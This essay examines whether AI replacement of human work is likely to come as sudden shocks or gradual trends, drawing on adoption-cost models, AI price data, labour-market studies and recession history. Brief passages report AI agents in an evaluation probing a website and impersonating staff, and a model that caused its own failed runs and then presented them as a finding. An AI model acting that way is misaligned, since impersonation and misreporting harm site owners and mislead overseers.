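# Sudden catastrophe and gradual change as ways the replacement of humans by machines could be stopped or sped up

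## Shocks, trends and what it means for machines to replace people

Machine replacement means that machines take over work or decisions that once needed people. People have feared it for about as long as there have been factories. The Luddites smashed stocking frames in 1811, and John Maynard Keynes warned of technological unemployment in 1930. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) conclude that employment over this period mostly moved, often painfully, into different work. They cite an estimate that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940.

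Artificial intelligence has reopened the question of whether machines will replace people, because a single system can now write, calculate, program and make decisions. People who expect such systems to replace a great deal of human labour still disagree about whether this would happen suddenly or gradually. Replacement could also be stopped in either way, since a war can halt a technology within weeks and public hostility can suppress one over decades. Comparing these routes requires defining a few terms and finding a way to estimate how much a given event speeds up or slows replacement.

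### Losing work and losing control

A person can lose work to a machine and still control it, and people also lose control of machines while keeping their work. Human control here means people's practical ability to set goals for economies, states and AI systems, and to correct and reverse what they do.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has had one small case of machines taking over work and another of people losing control of machines. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 can produce an acceptable basic chart in one try most of the time, and that Epoch now partly automates this step. Staff still decide which charts they want and could go back to making them at any time. Then in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, AI agents in another company's alignment evaluation (a test of whether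 AI systems behave as people intend) probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff, but reached no private data. Assuming nobody had told the agents to do this, people lost control of them for a while, but no one lost a job to them.

Across a whole society, losing work to machines and losing control to them may be connected. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes a path on which AI displaces human labour, people can no longer afford what they need to live, and they lose their autonomy as a result. Chin also describes a sudden loss of control to a superintelligent system. This pairing is close to the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risk (an existential catastrophe through one abrupt event) and accumulative risk (smaller harms that weaken society until a trigger brings collapse). But the claim that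 lost work leads to lost control is causal and needs its own evidence, because it doesn't follow from the meaning of the words.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper on how firms combine people and machines, derives the result that the relative price of the two determines who does a task. People can therefore keep their jobs even where AI is more productive at every task. For example, if a machine works twice as fast as a person but costs three times as much per hour, the same work costs 50% more when the machine does it.

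### Speed relative to adjustment

A shock is a change that arrives faster than workers, firms or governments can adjust to it. A trend is a change slow enough for them to adjust to at each step, with effects that add up over years. Both definitions deliberately omit a specific number of months.

In Esposito and Zhang's model, firms automate tasks in existing production while entrepreneurs develop new products, and existing products take time to expand when they become cheaper to make. In their simulations, paid hours fall 4.6% immediately if AI efficiency jumps all at once. If the same gain is spread over seven years, hours fall by only a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. If existing products can expand instantly, automation displaces no hours in total. So the same jump in technology can be a shock in one economy and hardly noticeable in another. The 4.6% depends on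 the assumed speed of expansion, so I would not rely on the exact figure.

Even a gradual change can happen too fast for the people it affects to adapt. Esposito and Zhang note that past adjustments have sometimes taken a generation. A change that takes fifteen years may therefore be a trend for an employer, who can wait for staff to retire, but a shock for a 50-year-old with one trade. By contrast, *Rethinking The Impact AI Might Have On Work*, an account of research on computer vision (software that interprets images), reports that ordinary job turnover exceeds the losses the researchers expected from automating visual tasks. As long as that holds, people leave such jobs faster than automation eliminates them.

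Crossing speed with direction gives four cases.

| | Speeds replacement up | Stops replacement |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | A recession hits, and firms buy machines instead of rehiring | A war cuts off the supply of AI chips |
| **Gradual** | AI keeps getting cheaper, and firms automate one task after another | Anger over lost jobs builds for years, and lawmakers restrict automation step by step |

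The categories overlap because a cause and its effect can unfold at different speeds. Chin's example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US stocks lost almost $1 trillion in market value and rebounded in less than half an hour. The fall was driven by one large sell order and then by selling from high-frequency algorithms, to which traders had handed over the market over a period of years.

### When a firm switches to the machine

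Most of the examples in the table affect automation at least partly through cost. As a basic rule, a firm automates a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker.

Let *w* be what a worker costs per hour and *m* what the machine costs today for the same amount of work. If the machine's cost falls at a continuous rate *g*, it stands at *m*e^(−*gt*) after *t* years, and it reaches the worker's cost at

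$$t^* = \frac{\ln(m/w)}{g}.$$

Now suppose that a one-off event multiplies the cost gap, meaning the ratio *m*/*w*, by a factor *s* and leaves everything else alone. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the adoption date moves by

$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln s}{g}.$$

An *s* above 1 delays adoption, and an *s* below 1 brings it forward (if the machine is then the cheaper option, the firm switches at once). The original gap does not appear in the second formula, so a given price rise delays adoption by the same number of years whether the machine was nearly competitive or far from it.

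Suppose a worker costs $40 an hour, a machine costs $60, and the machine's cost falls 10% a year, which makes *g* about 0.105. Employers adopt the machine after about 3.8 years. If the worker's wage rises 20%, to $48, the wait shrinks to about 2.1 years. If instead the machine's cost rises 50%, to $90, the wait grows to about 7.7 years.

These shifts have to last to change when the firm buys. A surcharge on machines that lapsed after one year would not delay this firm, since it was not going to buy until year four.

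### The same shock at AI's pace

A 10% annual fall is slow by the standards of AI. In *The plunging price of thought*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and follows the cheapest way to reach each score at each date. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

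A 13-fold annual fall makes *g* about 2.56. At that rate, the 50% jump in machine cost that delayed the invented firm by almost four years delays it by about two months, and the 20% wage rise brings adoption forward by less than four weeks. Even a tenfold rise in machine cost would delay adoption by only about eleven months. If whole jobs got cheaper to automate at this rate, very few price shocks would matter.

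The rate is uncertain and not constant. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the slower rate, the 50% jump takes about three months to offset. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, uses a different method and finds a much smaller decline. Zhu's index, which relates the list prices of all models on sale to their estimated capability, fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in logs) between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu also cites *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year.

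| Rate at which machine cost falls | *g* | Delay from a 50% rise in machine cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year (invented) | 0.105 | 3.8 years |
| About 40% a year (Zhu) | 0.51 | 9.5 months |
| 5-fold to 10-fold a year (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.6 to 2.3 | 2 to 3 months |
| 13-fold a year (Roodman) | 2.56 | 2 months |

Zhu's and Roodman's findings are compatible, since Roodman's figure fits a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu's covers the whole range of models on sale. Buyers who never switch gain almost nothing, because the prices of individual models, followed month by month, fell only 0.07 a year in logs. For a firm stuck with one model at that rate, the 50% jump would mean a delay of nearly six years. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of Epoch's report, lists among its limits that real users do not keep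 switching to the cheapest option.

### Why a benchmark score is cheaper than a worker

A firm compares a wage with the cost of getting acceptable work from a machine. In Esposito and Zhang's version of the adoption rule, that cost includes retries, human review and correction, and the firm pays employees their wages to do the reviewing.

The need for human checking can considerably delay the switch to machines. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a task takes a $40-an-hour worker one hour. The machine needs $30 of computing, plus 45 minutes of checking by a colleague, which costs another $30. The total is $60, as before, but only the computing gets cheaper. The firm has to wait until computing costs $10, which takes about five months at the 13-fold rate, whereas a $60 machine that needed no checking would take about two. If checking takes a full hour, the firm never switches, even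 if computing is free. A shock can also increase the checking required. If an insurer reacts to a scandal by demanding 54 minutes of checking instead of 45, computing has to fall to $4, which delays adoption by about another four months, longer than a 50% rise in the price of computing would.

There is good evidence that the checking burden is large. Hong and colleagues gave leading models tasks that Epoch's employees do regularly and graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and a person would still have to find and fix the rest. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*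 (Hong, 2026), tested six models, and none met the standard for employees.

Results for paid freelance work are similar but changing quickly. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best agent finished 16.1% of a set of real projects at professional quality in mid-2026, up from 2.5% about eight months earlier. Grading the work is also hard to automate for now. When the evaluators tried using AI judges, the judges scored one model almost three times too high.

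Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, find that good accuracy can be fairly cheap while near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more. The cheapest arrangement is therefore often partial automation, where the machine does part of a task and people do the rest. They estimate that firms acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for tasks exposed to computer vision, and considerably more when one AI service can spread its development costs over many firms.

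Earlier work on computer vision had already shown that tasks machines can do are not always profitable to automate. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, argued that measures of what AI could affect cannot predict how fast automation will spread. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* reports that 80% of computer vision tasks were technically feasible to automate, but only 23%, measured by pay, were also cost-effective once the cost of adapting the software to each firm was included. AI prices have fallen a long way since, so the 23% figure is out of date. But there is no obvious reason for the cost of adapting a system to a particular firm to fall as fast.

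This evidence suggests that the *g* that matters for jobs is well below 2.56, but nobody has measured it well. Zhu tried to build an index of the price per completed task, but could not tell from the data whether that price was rising or falling. The length of a delay is therefore very uncertain, because ln(*s*)/*g* grows without limit as *g* approaches zero.

### Events the formula cannot handle

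The formula covers an event that shifts costs once. The effect of an event that changes *g* grows with the remaining cost gap. If the annual cost decline of the invented $60 machine slows from 10% to 5%, the wait rises from 3.8 years to 7.9, about the same delay as the 50% price jump causes. But for a machine that starts at $400, the price jump still adds only 3.8 years, while the slowdown adds 23. Losing chip supply would probably do both at once, since it would make existing computing more expensive and slow the research that brings costs down.

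Law fits the formula even less well, because a firm cannot buy a forbidden machine at any price. The freelance test ran into a mild version of this when the US government restricted access to Fable 5, the leading model, after the evaluators had scored only 218 of the test's 240 projects. Cheaper computing would not have let them score the other 22. A legal halt lasts only as long as the law, and if research continues in the meantime, costs keep falling. At 13-fold a year, machines would be 169 times cheaper at the end of a two-year ban than at the start. Engineers call such a stock of developed but unused capability an overhang, and firms could deploy it all at once on the day the ban ended.

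## Slow replacement at work: falling costs, ageing workforces and the evidence to 2026

A machine usually becomes cheap enough for one task long before it is cheap enough for a whole job, so a firm can replace a lot of human work without closing a department. Suppose ten clerks each spend a tenth of the week on routine letters, and software takes over the letters. Each clerk still has other work to do, but together they now have one clerk's worth of spare time. When one of them retires, the employer divides that person's remaining work among the other nine instead of hiring a replacement. A year or two later the software becomes good enough at filing, and the employer leaves another retiree's job unfilled.

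From outside, replacing workers by leaving jobs unfilled looks like weak hiring. Suppose a firm has 1,000 staff, of whom 100 leave every year for ordinary reasons. If AI saves the firm 2% of its work each year, it recruits 80 people in the first year instead of 100. Its staff shrinks by 2%, but its hiring falls by 20%. If half the recruits are normally beginners and the firm makes the whole cut among them, it takes on 30 beginners instead of 50, a fall of 40%. After five years, the firm has dismissed nobody and its headcount is about 90% of what it was.

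Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* quotes the Federal Reserve's Beige Book, a collection of anecdotal reports from businesses. Many of the Fed's contacts thought that even modest use of AI would let them leave some jobs unfilled or skip a year of entry-level hiring.

Averages can also hide big shifts between jobs. In DT Next's *Broken Doomsday*, the economist Luis Garicano notes that the number of US computer programmers, who write code, fell 30% between May 2022 and May 2025. The number of software developers, who also work out what users need, rose 10%. The US lost 130,000 customer service roles to automation in the year to May 2025, yet total employment in the 18 occupations where AI could do or speed up the most tasks fell only 0.2%.

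### Ageing and robots

Retirements make this kind of replacement painless, and an ageing workforce can also give firms a reason to automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, studied this incentive for industrial robots. In their model, people up to the age of 55 do manual production work and older people do support work. When the younger group shrinks relative to the older one, production wages rise, so ageing raises *w* in the adoption rule.

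To test this they compared 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. Their measure of robot use is the number of industrial robots per thousand industrial workers, and their measure of ageing is the expected change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. (A robot lasts about 12 years, so a buyer in the 2010s has to think ahead.) The main regression is

$$\frac{\Delta R_c}{L_c} = \beta \, \text{Ageing}_c + \Gamma X_c + \varepsilon_c,$$

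where the left side is the yearly increase in robots in country *c* per thousand industrial workers, with employment fixed at its 1990 level, and *X* holds controls such as income, population and schooling. They estimate β at 0.73, with a standard error of 0.22. Germany's ageing measure is about 20 points higher than that of the United States, which works out at 0.15 more robots per thousand workers each year, or about three over the whole period. That is half the gap in robot adoption between the two countries.

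Ten points of extra ageing go with about 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, when the average country added only about three. Ageing alone accounts for about 35% of the variation between countries. In principle, robots could instead be changing countries' age structures by affecting who migrates where. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1985, and got a very similar result.

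It is doubtful how far this carries over to AI. They looked for the same effect on computers and found none. This fits their theory, in which the effect comes from a shortage of manual production workers. AI has so far mostly taken on office tasks. In the model, ageing makes the support workers who do such tasks relatively plentiful, which if anything weakens the incentive to automate their work.

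The other effect of ageing, that retirements hide lost positions, doesn't depend on the type of machine. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, and unemployment still fell to 4%. According to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026), retirements and tighter immigration have reduced competition for work so much that some economists think the country needs almost no net new jobs to keep unemployment steady. In such an economy, machines could take over several percent of all work within a few years with hardly any rise in unemployment. A shrinking population may also slow invention, however.

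### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that entry-level hiring is already shrinking. It uses the payroll company ADP's records of millions of US workers to compare age groups in occupations more and less exposed to AI since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In the August 2026 revision, which extends the data to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in less exposed ones. A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job loss.

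The 19% is the fall in young people's employment in the more exposed occupations relative to the others, not the share of their jobs that has gone. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) explain in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that young people's employment fell about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the others, and 0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81. A graduate who becomes a care worker instead of a programmer therefore widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in the more exposed occupations and raising it in the others.

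The pattern fits slow replacement closely in other respects. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay has hardly changed. The declines are in occupations where people tend to use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it more as an aid. Young people have also lost ground in work that relies on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers have gained in jobs that rely on knowledge from practice.

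Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and say they can't yet tell how much of the gap is due to AI. US hiring in 2025 was the worst outside a recession since 2002, and a hiring slump hurts people who don't yet have a job. But a general slump should also have hurt young people in less exposed occupations. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or control for remote work and rising interest rates, and it kept widening long after rates peaked. It shrinks when they control for education, so some of it may reflect a poor market for graduates. Part of the gap also opened before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

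### Danish firms that adopted AI and firms that did not

Checking whether the firms that use AI are the ones that stopped hiring gets closer to the cause. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) did this in Denmark, using a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, from accountants to teachers. It linked their answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, and compared adopters with non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived. The estimated differences in earnings and hours centre on zero and rule out average effects larger than 2%.

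Young Danes in occupations exposed to AI fell behind in the job market, as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut early-career hiring more than other workplaces did. This counts against the simplest explanation, that firms adopt AI and stop recruiting.

The result could miss job losses caused by AI. If firms that adopt AI take customers from firms that don't, for example, the jobs disappear at the firms without AI, and comparing the two groups doesn't show that AI was the cause. The records also stop in December 2024, before the last four points of the American gap appeared and before agents could do much office work on their own.

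The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) notes that other researchers have found similar falls in hiring of young exposed workers in the US and Britain. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger also find a decline in junior employment. Humlum and Vestergaard are wary of that line of research because it infers adoption from the AI skills listed in job advertisements, and firms can use chatbots without advertising for those skills.

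Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, however, presents work with the Budget Lab at Yale in which the shares of Americans in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed remarkably steady after ChatGPT's release, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs did not rise. These findings don't contradict the payroll study, because people who were never hired may not appear in either figure. A Brookings review, *Research on AI and the labor market*, calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. That seems fair for the claim that AI caused the decline, but too strong for the decline itself, which shows up in the United States, Denmark and Britain.

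### Why firms are slow to adopt

In *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?*, McCrory (2026) reports that one in five American companies uses AI in at least one part of its business, but finds no job in which AI systematically handles every task. McCrory reports this limit despite being head of economics at Anthropic, which sells AI.

One reason is that jobs are bundles of tasks. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026) uses radiology as its example. Ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outdo them within five years, or perhaps ten. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared. Yet radiologists are scarce, partly because an ageing population needs more scans, and some hospitals have backlogs of more than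 a month. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare what they see with a patient's history, decide how urgent it is, explain it and sign the report.

Garicano argues in DT Next that such tasks are hard to separate. A doctor who has to defend a diagnosis and carry out the treatment needs to understand the reasoning behind it, so handing diagnosis entirely to a machine makes the rest of the job worse. Many jobs also need a person who can be held responsible.

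Poor implementation is another brake. In Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet*, Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School estimates that AI could already automate or assist with 41% of all work tasks, but that only about a third of firms' AI experiments succeed. Fuller blames faulty data and untrained staff who use AI like a search engine. The Danish survey fits this. About 7% of workers use chatbots daily where the employer does nothing to promote them, against 28% where it encourages use, provides its own chatbot and trains people. (Keener workplaces may simply have keener workers.)

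Some of these brakes will last longer than others. Firms mostly need time and money to improve training and clean up their data, and Fuller expects adoption to rise as cheaper, more specialised agents arrive. Fuller's colleague Raffaella Sadun warns executives that when they cut staff, they lose knowledge of the firm that isn't in any job description. But a firm that ignores this warning saves money immediately, while any harm comes later. The need for someone to take responsibility seems likely to last longer, because it depends on law and on what customers will accept.

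### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Layoff announcements seem like a more direct measure of replacement, since employers state their reasons. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 12,742 US job cuts that employers blamed on AI in 2024, 54,836 in 2025 and 87,714 in the first five months of 2026, according to Outlook Business' *AI Overtakes All Other Reasons For US Job Cuts As Layoffs Surge* (2026). For the first half of 2026, Financial Express' *US job cuts plunge 40%* (2026) gives 101,743, or 23% of all announced cuts. The cuts blamed on AI in those six months equal about 0.06% of the American labour force.

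The count probably varies more from month to month than automation itself does. Subtracting one total from the other gives about 14,000 cuts for June, over 60% fewer than the 38,579 in May, and AI's usefulness did not fall that much in a month. The Business Times reported in *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (2026) that by October economic conditions had overtaken AI as the year's most common reason for cuts. In November employers blamed AI for 20,992 of 75,321 cuts, according to Interfax's *Число увольнений в компаниях США в январе-ноябре упало до минимума* (2026), although total cuts for the year so far were down 41%.

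Employers also have motives to blame layoffs on AI. Outlook Business reports that the researcher Fabian Stephany suspects many use it as an excuse. Investors may also reward them for it. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) mentions the shoe company Allbirds, whose shares rose about 600% after it announced a move into AI. Some technology firms are cutting staff to pay for AI investment, so AI causes those job losses even if no machine takes over the work.

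All of this suggests that the count is too high. But the count also leaves out vacancies that employers decided not to fill, which account for most of the adjustment if Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right.

### A slow decline by 2050 or a sudden one by 2030

Economists mostly expect the slow pattern to continue. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with outstanding records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Their paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, is a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, the Chicago Fed and several universities. Respondents estimated the probability of three levels of AI capability by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost any freelance software job that takes a person five days.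 In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now.

They also forecast labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025.

| AI progress by 2030 | Economists' average probability | Median participation forecast, 2030 | Median participation forecast, 2050 |
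|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | between slow and rapid | between slow and rapid |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 59.3% | 55.0% |
| No scenario assumed | | 61.0% | 58.3% |

All the groups expect participation to be lower if AI progress is faster. The expected difference between slow and rapid progress in 2050 is 4.2 percentage points, or roughly 10 million people at today's population. The economists are very unsure, though. Their pooled forecasts give about a one-in-seven chance that participation falls below 45% by 2050 if progress is rapid. Experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes is mostly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

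The sample has weaknesses. The organisers contacted 4,866 experts but few took part, and only two of the 69 economists came from the pool of famous names. Labour-force participation is also a poor test of AI's effects, at least for now. It had slipped to 61.8% by November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). That is already half the fall the economists expected by 2030, but the explanations offered are retirement and immigration.

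Several heads of AI companies predict a much more sudden change. In spring 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that jobs would "definitely" go away. Goldman Sachs, by contrast, expects unemployment to rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjust, Transformer reports.

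Amodei's forecast and the economists' rapid scenario involve similar numbers of people. At 10% unemployment, about 17 million Americans would be out of work, some 10 million more than in November 2026, which is about as many as the rapid scenario removes from the labour force because of AI. But Amodei expects this by 2030, while the economists expect it by 2050 and only in a scenario they give a 14% chance. They expect unemployment of only about 6% in that scenario, because people would stop looking for work or never start, and far fewer would be laid off and searching at the same time.

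### Whether a calm start predicts a gradual change

Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told the Harvard Gazette that AI's effects on the labour market so far have "very little predictive power" for the next five, ten or fifteen years. If so, four quiet years are weak evidence that the economists are right. Elmendorf thinks significant job losses are very likely over the next couple of decades, but that most of the people affected will find new work. He has co-written four scenarios, from mild to severe, without saying which is most likely.

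Elmendorf's caution is justified, because people who predict a sudden break also expect a quiet beginning. As Transformer notes, even Amodei's forecast implies a first phase of partial automation and fewer entry-level hires. Suppose you had put the chance of a sudden break by 2030 at 15%, and the chance of a calm 2026 at 70% if the break was coming and 90% if it wasn't. Seeing a calm 2026 would then lower your estimate of a break to about 12%. If job losses to automation cluster in recessions, the calm is even weaker evidence against a break, since there hasn't been a recession in which those losses would show up.

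Some of the reasons for slow adoption could make a later change more abrupt. If two of a job's ten tasks still need a person, automating the other eight barely affects employment, but automating the last two ends the job. Thousands of firms that employ people for the same two tasks could all stop at around the same time. However, jobs differ in which tasks still need a person and firms differ in their costs, so the job losses would be spread over years, though nobody has measured how widely.

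The history of past technologies is the best argument for expecting gradual change. Electricity took decades to bring economic benefits because businesses had to redesign their buildings and processes around it. Predictions of mass unemployment have repeatedly failed, as did Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. Mint's *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* points out that technological progress has never reduced the overall demand for human labour in modern history. Even Engels' pause, the period of slow working-class wage growth during the Industrial Revolution, now looks milder than it once did.

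That record shows that firms take a long time to reorganise. This should apply to AI as well, although AI agents may be able to do part of the reorganising. The record also shows that displaced workers find new jobs, but this is a weaker precedent for AI, because each earlier technology took over only some kinds of work and left the rest to people. The economist Anton Korinek argues in Transformer that sufficiently intelligent machines would learn the new jobs too and leave workers with "nothing to switch to". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argues that AI may pick up new skills faster than displaced workers can retrain. If so, even steady progress in AI would be a shock for the people it displaces.

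## How recessions, disasters and labour shortages speed up automation

Machines can improve at a steady pace and still put people out of work in bursts. A firm usually has to reorganise before it can use a new machine, and reorganising costs more when the firm is busy. Suppose new software would save an insurance office $60,000 a year after running costs, but the office has to stop normal work for a month to move its files and retrain people. In a good year the office would lose $200,000 of profit that month, so the software would take more than three years to pay for itself. In a slump it would lose only $50,000, and the software would pay for itself in ten months. A manager who wants the money back within two years will therefore wait for a slump.

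If many managers do this, unused technology builds up in good years, and firms put it to use at around the same time in the next recession. A sudden loss of workers, from a disaster or a new immigration law, has a more direct effect because it raises the cost of labour, so under the adoption rule the machine becomes the cheaper option sooner. Recessions tend to hold wages down, which on its own would delay automation. If recessions speed it up, the reason has to be something like the cheaper month at the insurance office.

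### Routine jobs that did not come back

In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, Jaimovich and Siu (2012) looked for such bursts in the United States. In their 2018 revision, they use the government's monthly household survey from July 1967 to December 2017 and measure employment relative to the population aged 16 and over. They class a job as routine if it consists of a fairly small set of specific activities done by following well-defined instructions. These are sales and office jobs (bank tellers, secretaries, travel agents) and most blue-collar jobs (machine operators, mechanics, assemblers). Managers, doctors and programmers have non-routine jobs, and so do janitors and home care aides. Routine jobs made up about 56% of employment in 1982 and 42% in 2017.

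The number of routine jobs relative to population hardly changed until the late 1980s, then fell by about a quarter between 1990 and 2017. Jaimovich and Siu find that 88% of this fall happened in windows around recessions, each running from six months before the recession began to six months after it ended. By the official recession dates, those windows cover only about a fifth of the period. Routine employment was roughly flat between recessions.

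Over the same years the United States began to have jobless recoveries, in which output picks up after a recession and employment doesn't.

| Year the recession ended | Months until employment stopped falling | Months until employment regained its level at the recession's end |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 6 | 16 |
| 1975 | 4 | 10 |
| 1982 | 2 | 4 |
| 1991 | 17 | 31 |
| 2001 | 23 | 55 |
| 2009 | 23 | 76 |

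Output recovered about as fast after the last three recessions as after the first three. It took an average of nine months to regain half its losses, compared with seven months earlier.

Routine workers accounted for 97% of the jobs lost in the 1970 and 1975 recessions and for about 90% in the last three. Until the 1980s employers took on routine workers again within months, but from 1991 they didn't. Jaimovich and Siu replaced the path of routine employment after each of the last three recessions with its average path after the first three, and found that total employment would then have started to recover after five to seven months. Doing the same for manufacturing made much less difference, so the decline of factories can't explain the pattern.

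This exercise identifies the jobs that failed to return but can't establish why. The economists Foote and Ryan argue that the recessions were bigger shocks to the whole economy and that the loss of routine jobs played a minor part. Gaggl and Kaufmann (2015), in *The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, tested the two explanations with a statistical model that grouped occupations only by how their employment moved over the business cycle. Without using any information about what people do at work, the model produced almost the same split between routine and non-routine jobs, with a break around 1990. Before the break, routine employment shrank 0.7% a quarter in recessions and grew 0.19% a quarter in good times. After it, the recession losses nearly doubled and the growth disappeared. Gaggl and Kaufmann agree that recessions became harsher, but attribute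 the slow recoveries mostly to routine jobs. However, some of those jobs went abroad, and employment counts can't separate them from the ones that machines took over.

Even these bursts of decline in routine jobs came largely from reduced hiring. Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014), in *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, followed individuals in the same survey and found that much of the decline came from people without work becoming less likely to move into routine jobs. Changes among young people contributed most. The shortfall of young workers in jobs exposed to AI looks similar, though so far it has appeared without a recession.

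### Job advertisements after 2008

If recessions make firms reorganise, firms should have changed most where the 2007–09 recession was worst. Hershbein and Kahn (2016) tested this in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, using nearly 100 million online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015. They measured how the advertisements in each American metropolitan area changed from before the recession, and compared harder-hit areas with those that suffered less.

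In hard-hit areas, job advertisements became about 5 percentage points more likely to list education and experience requirements, and 2 to 3 points more likely to list cognitive or computer skills. Firms there also bought more personal computers than firms elsewhere, and the firms that invested most were more likely to raise their requirements. This fits a shift to production methods that use more technology and more skilled people to work with it.

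A simpler explanation is that employers get choosier when many people are looking for work. *Upskilling*, a study of the same recession, estimates that the rise in unemployment accounts for only 18% to 25% of the increase in requirements. Choosiness should also fade as workers become scarce again, but in Hershbein and Kahn's data most of the increase was still there in 2015, when most measures of the local job markets had recovered.

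The persistence also helps show whether a recession causes extra automation or only brings it forward. If the hard-hit cities had only made changes that every city was about to make, the other cities should have caught up within a few years. They hadn't by 2015. They may have done so later, but six years is already a long time for office software.

Routine office workers fared better than the stepwise loss of routine jobs would suggest. In hard-hit areas, factory and other manual routine workers faced more layoffs, and their employment stayed low. Clerical and sales employment fell no more there than elsewhere, and those jobs became more skilled and slightly better paid. The finding for office workers may be more relevant to AI, which mostly does office tasks, although clerks who lack the new skills still lose out.

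### Other rich countries

Firms in Europe and Japan bought computers too, so if technology caused America's jobless recoveries, other rich countries should have had them as well. In *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, Graetz and Michaels (2016) examined 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011, using data on 28 industries. They found jobless recoveries in the United States but not in the other countries taken together. In those countries, output recovered more slowly after 1985 than before, but employment did not recover significantly more slowly. Industries with a lot of routine work had deeper recessions than others, but this gap existed before 1985 and did not widen afterwards.

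Industry data could miss some replacement, because a bank that replaces clerks with analysts stays in the same industry. But Graetz and Michaels also looked at workers with mid-level education, who do much of the routine work, and found that their employment recovered about as well in routine-heavy industries as in others. Jaimovich and Siu reach a different answer for 14 European countries. In their data, employment rebounded in the year after recessions before 1990 but kept falling in the year after later ones. They divide each rebound by the jobs lost in the recession, which makes the measure very erratic when few jobs were lost. They accept that the link outside the United States needs more study.

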